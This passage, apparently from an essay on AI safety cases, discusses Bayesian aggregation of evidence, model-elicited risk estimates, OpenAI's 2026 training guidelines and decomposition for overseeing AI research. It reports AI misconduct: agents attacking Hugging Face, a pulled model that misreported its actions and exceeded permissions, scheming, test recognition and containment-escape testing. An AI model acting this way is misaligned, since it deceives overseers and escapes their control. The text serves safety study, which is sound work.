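New evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the old evidence alone but expected if the claim is true. A model that has passed ten studies would almost certainly pass an eleventh that makes the same assumption, so the right-hand side is close to 1 and the eleventh study adds almost nothing.

Bloomfield and Rushby have also proposed mapping the relations between pieces of evidence with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts affect the probability of which others. A network for the ten studies would give the correct 5% if it included the shared assumption, but someone would have to know about the assumption to include it.

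The probabilities at the bottom of the tree are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o mini to estimate how likely various defeaters were to be justified, and let them revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's. The copies assigned a probability of 67% to the worry that developers have reasons not to shut a model down, and 19% to the worry that a model might scheme and get around its training. When the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates typically varied by only four to seven percentage points.

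Agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence of accuracy, because the copies can share an error, as they did on Fermi problems. In a test on 100 forecasting questions, the copies' probabilities were better calibrated than those from the forecasting website Metaculus. But those questions had known answers, and nobody has a similar record of which doubts about safety cases turned out to be justified.

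Safety engineers mostly distrust these numbers. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and only one had a positive opinion. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves consider the absolute figures for higher-level claims nearly meaningless and recommend using them only for comparisons. In the example, raising confidence in the monitoring from 60% to 90% would raise the overall figure from about 20% to 30%, while complete certainty about the revision of the safety case would raise it only to about 22%. The company should therefore work on the monitoring first, even if it does not believe either total.

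### OpenAI's guidelines

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely only on sandboxes, the closed environments where it trains and tests models. At the end of September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers produce structured safety documents before continuing to train any frontier model by reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

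According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. Some are specific enough for an auditor to check, such as whether a company keeps its records of what agents did in storage that nobody can alter. Deciding whether a training dataset still rewards cheating takes more judgement. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set limits beyond which training cannot continue. This would help check the assumption the ten studies shared.

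*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, describes a proposal under which several senior managers would review each safety case and any of them could stop the training. Several reviewers are less likely than one to overlook a fatal flaw, but they may all miss it if the safety case leaves it out. The managers responsible for the training would also be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if nobody responded to an urgent alert in time.

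By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before its public release. OpenAI also uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent harm. This works best if no single cause can defeat several layers at once. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment by trying to escape it and to reach agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

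Deciding not to deploy a model takes much less evidence than deciding to deploy it. One serious failure can be enough to reject a model, just as one bad clause can be enough to reject a contract, but a model that passes every test may still have a fault that none of them could detect. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi's commentary, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's explanation that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed its permissions. Zvi was unsure whether OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but thought that following them fully would be a great improvement on current practice.

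### When splitting still helps

Bowkis and colleagues still consider decomposition worthwhile whenever people can judge each part more accurately than the whole, but they say it is an open question how often this is true of safety research. For example, an expert may have no reliable opinion on whether a model is scheming but a fairly good one on whether a particular test could reveal it.

Judging a question through its sub-questions can be less reliable than judging it directly, even when each sub-question is easier. If the final answer is right only when every verdict is right, a judge's small chances of error on the sub-questions can add up to more than the chance of error on the whole question. Splitting the question would still show critics which verdicts to examine.

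The main alternative is for developers to train agents on tasks that people can judge, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the agents also become good at designing tests that reveal dishonesty. This depends on solving the same problem, because to know whether it had worked, people would need to judge the new tests or reliably predict how skills carry over from one task to another. Decomposition might help them judge the new tests.

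To study any of these methods, researchers need fuzzy questions whose answers someone knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest questions that experts can judge and laypeople cannot, or finished research that is too recent for the model to have seen in training. Success on the first kind would not show that a method also works where the experts themselves are systematically wrong. They propose the following experiments:

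- Give agents the notes and code from a completed research project, and compare how well they and people continue it.
- Test how well agents predict events that are related to one another, to see whether they can combine correlated evidence.
- Have non-experts work with agents on research problems that others have already solved, and vary how the teams divide and review the work.
- Train models on various easier tasks and measure which kinds of training improve their work on research problems with known answers.
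- Study the inner workings of models to understand how skills carry over from one task to another.
- Design oversight methods that allow for correlated evidence, and test whether they help non-experts more than existing methods do.
- Compare other ways of helping non-experts judge difficult work.
- Tell one agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and record which errors people miss when other agents help them look.
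- Have an agent replace a large collection of research with a few new studies that contain as much of the same information as possible.

In the last experiment, the new studies would be scored by how well a second agent could predict the original papers' conclusions from them alone. People could check a few studies much more thoroughly than hundreds, and would have fewer relations between them to work out. But if a shared assumption had led all the original papers to a wrong conclusion, new studies that led the second agent to the same conclusion would still score well.
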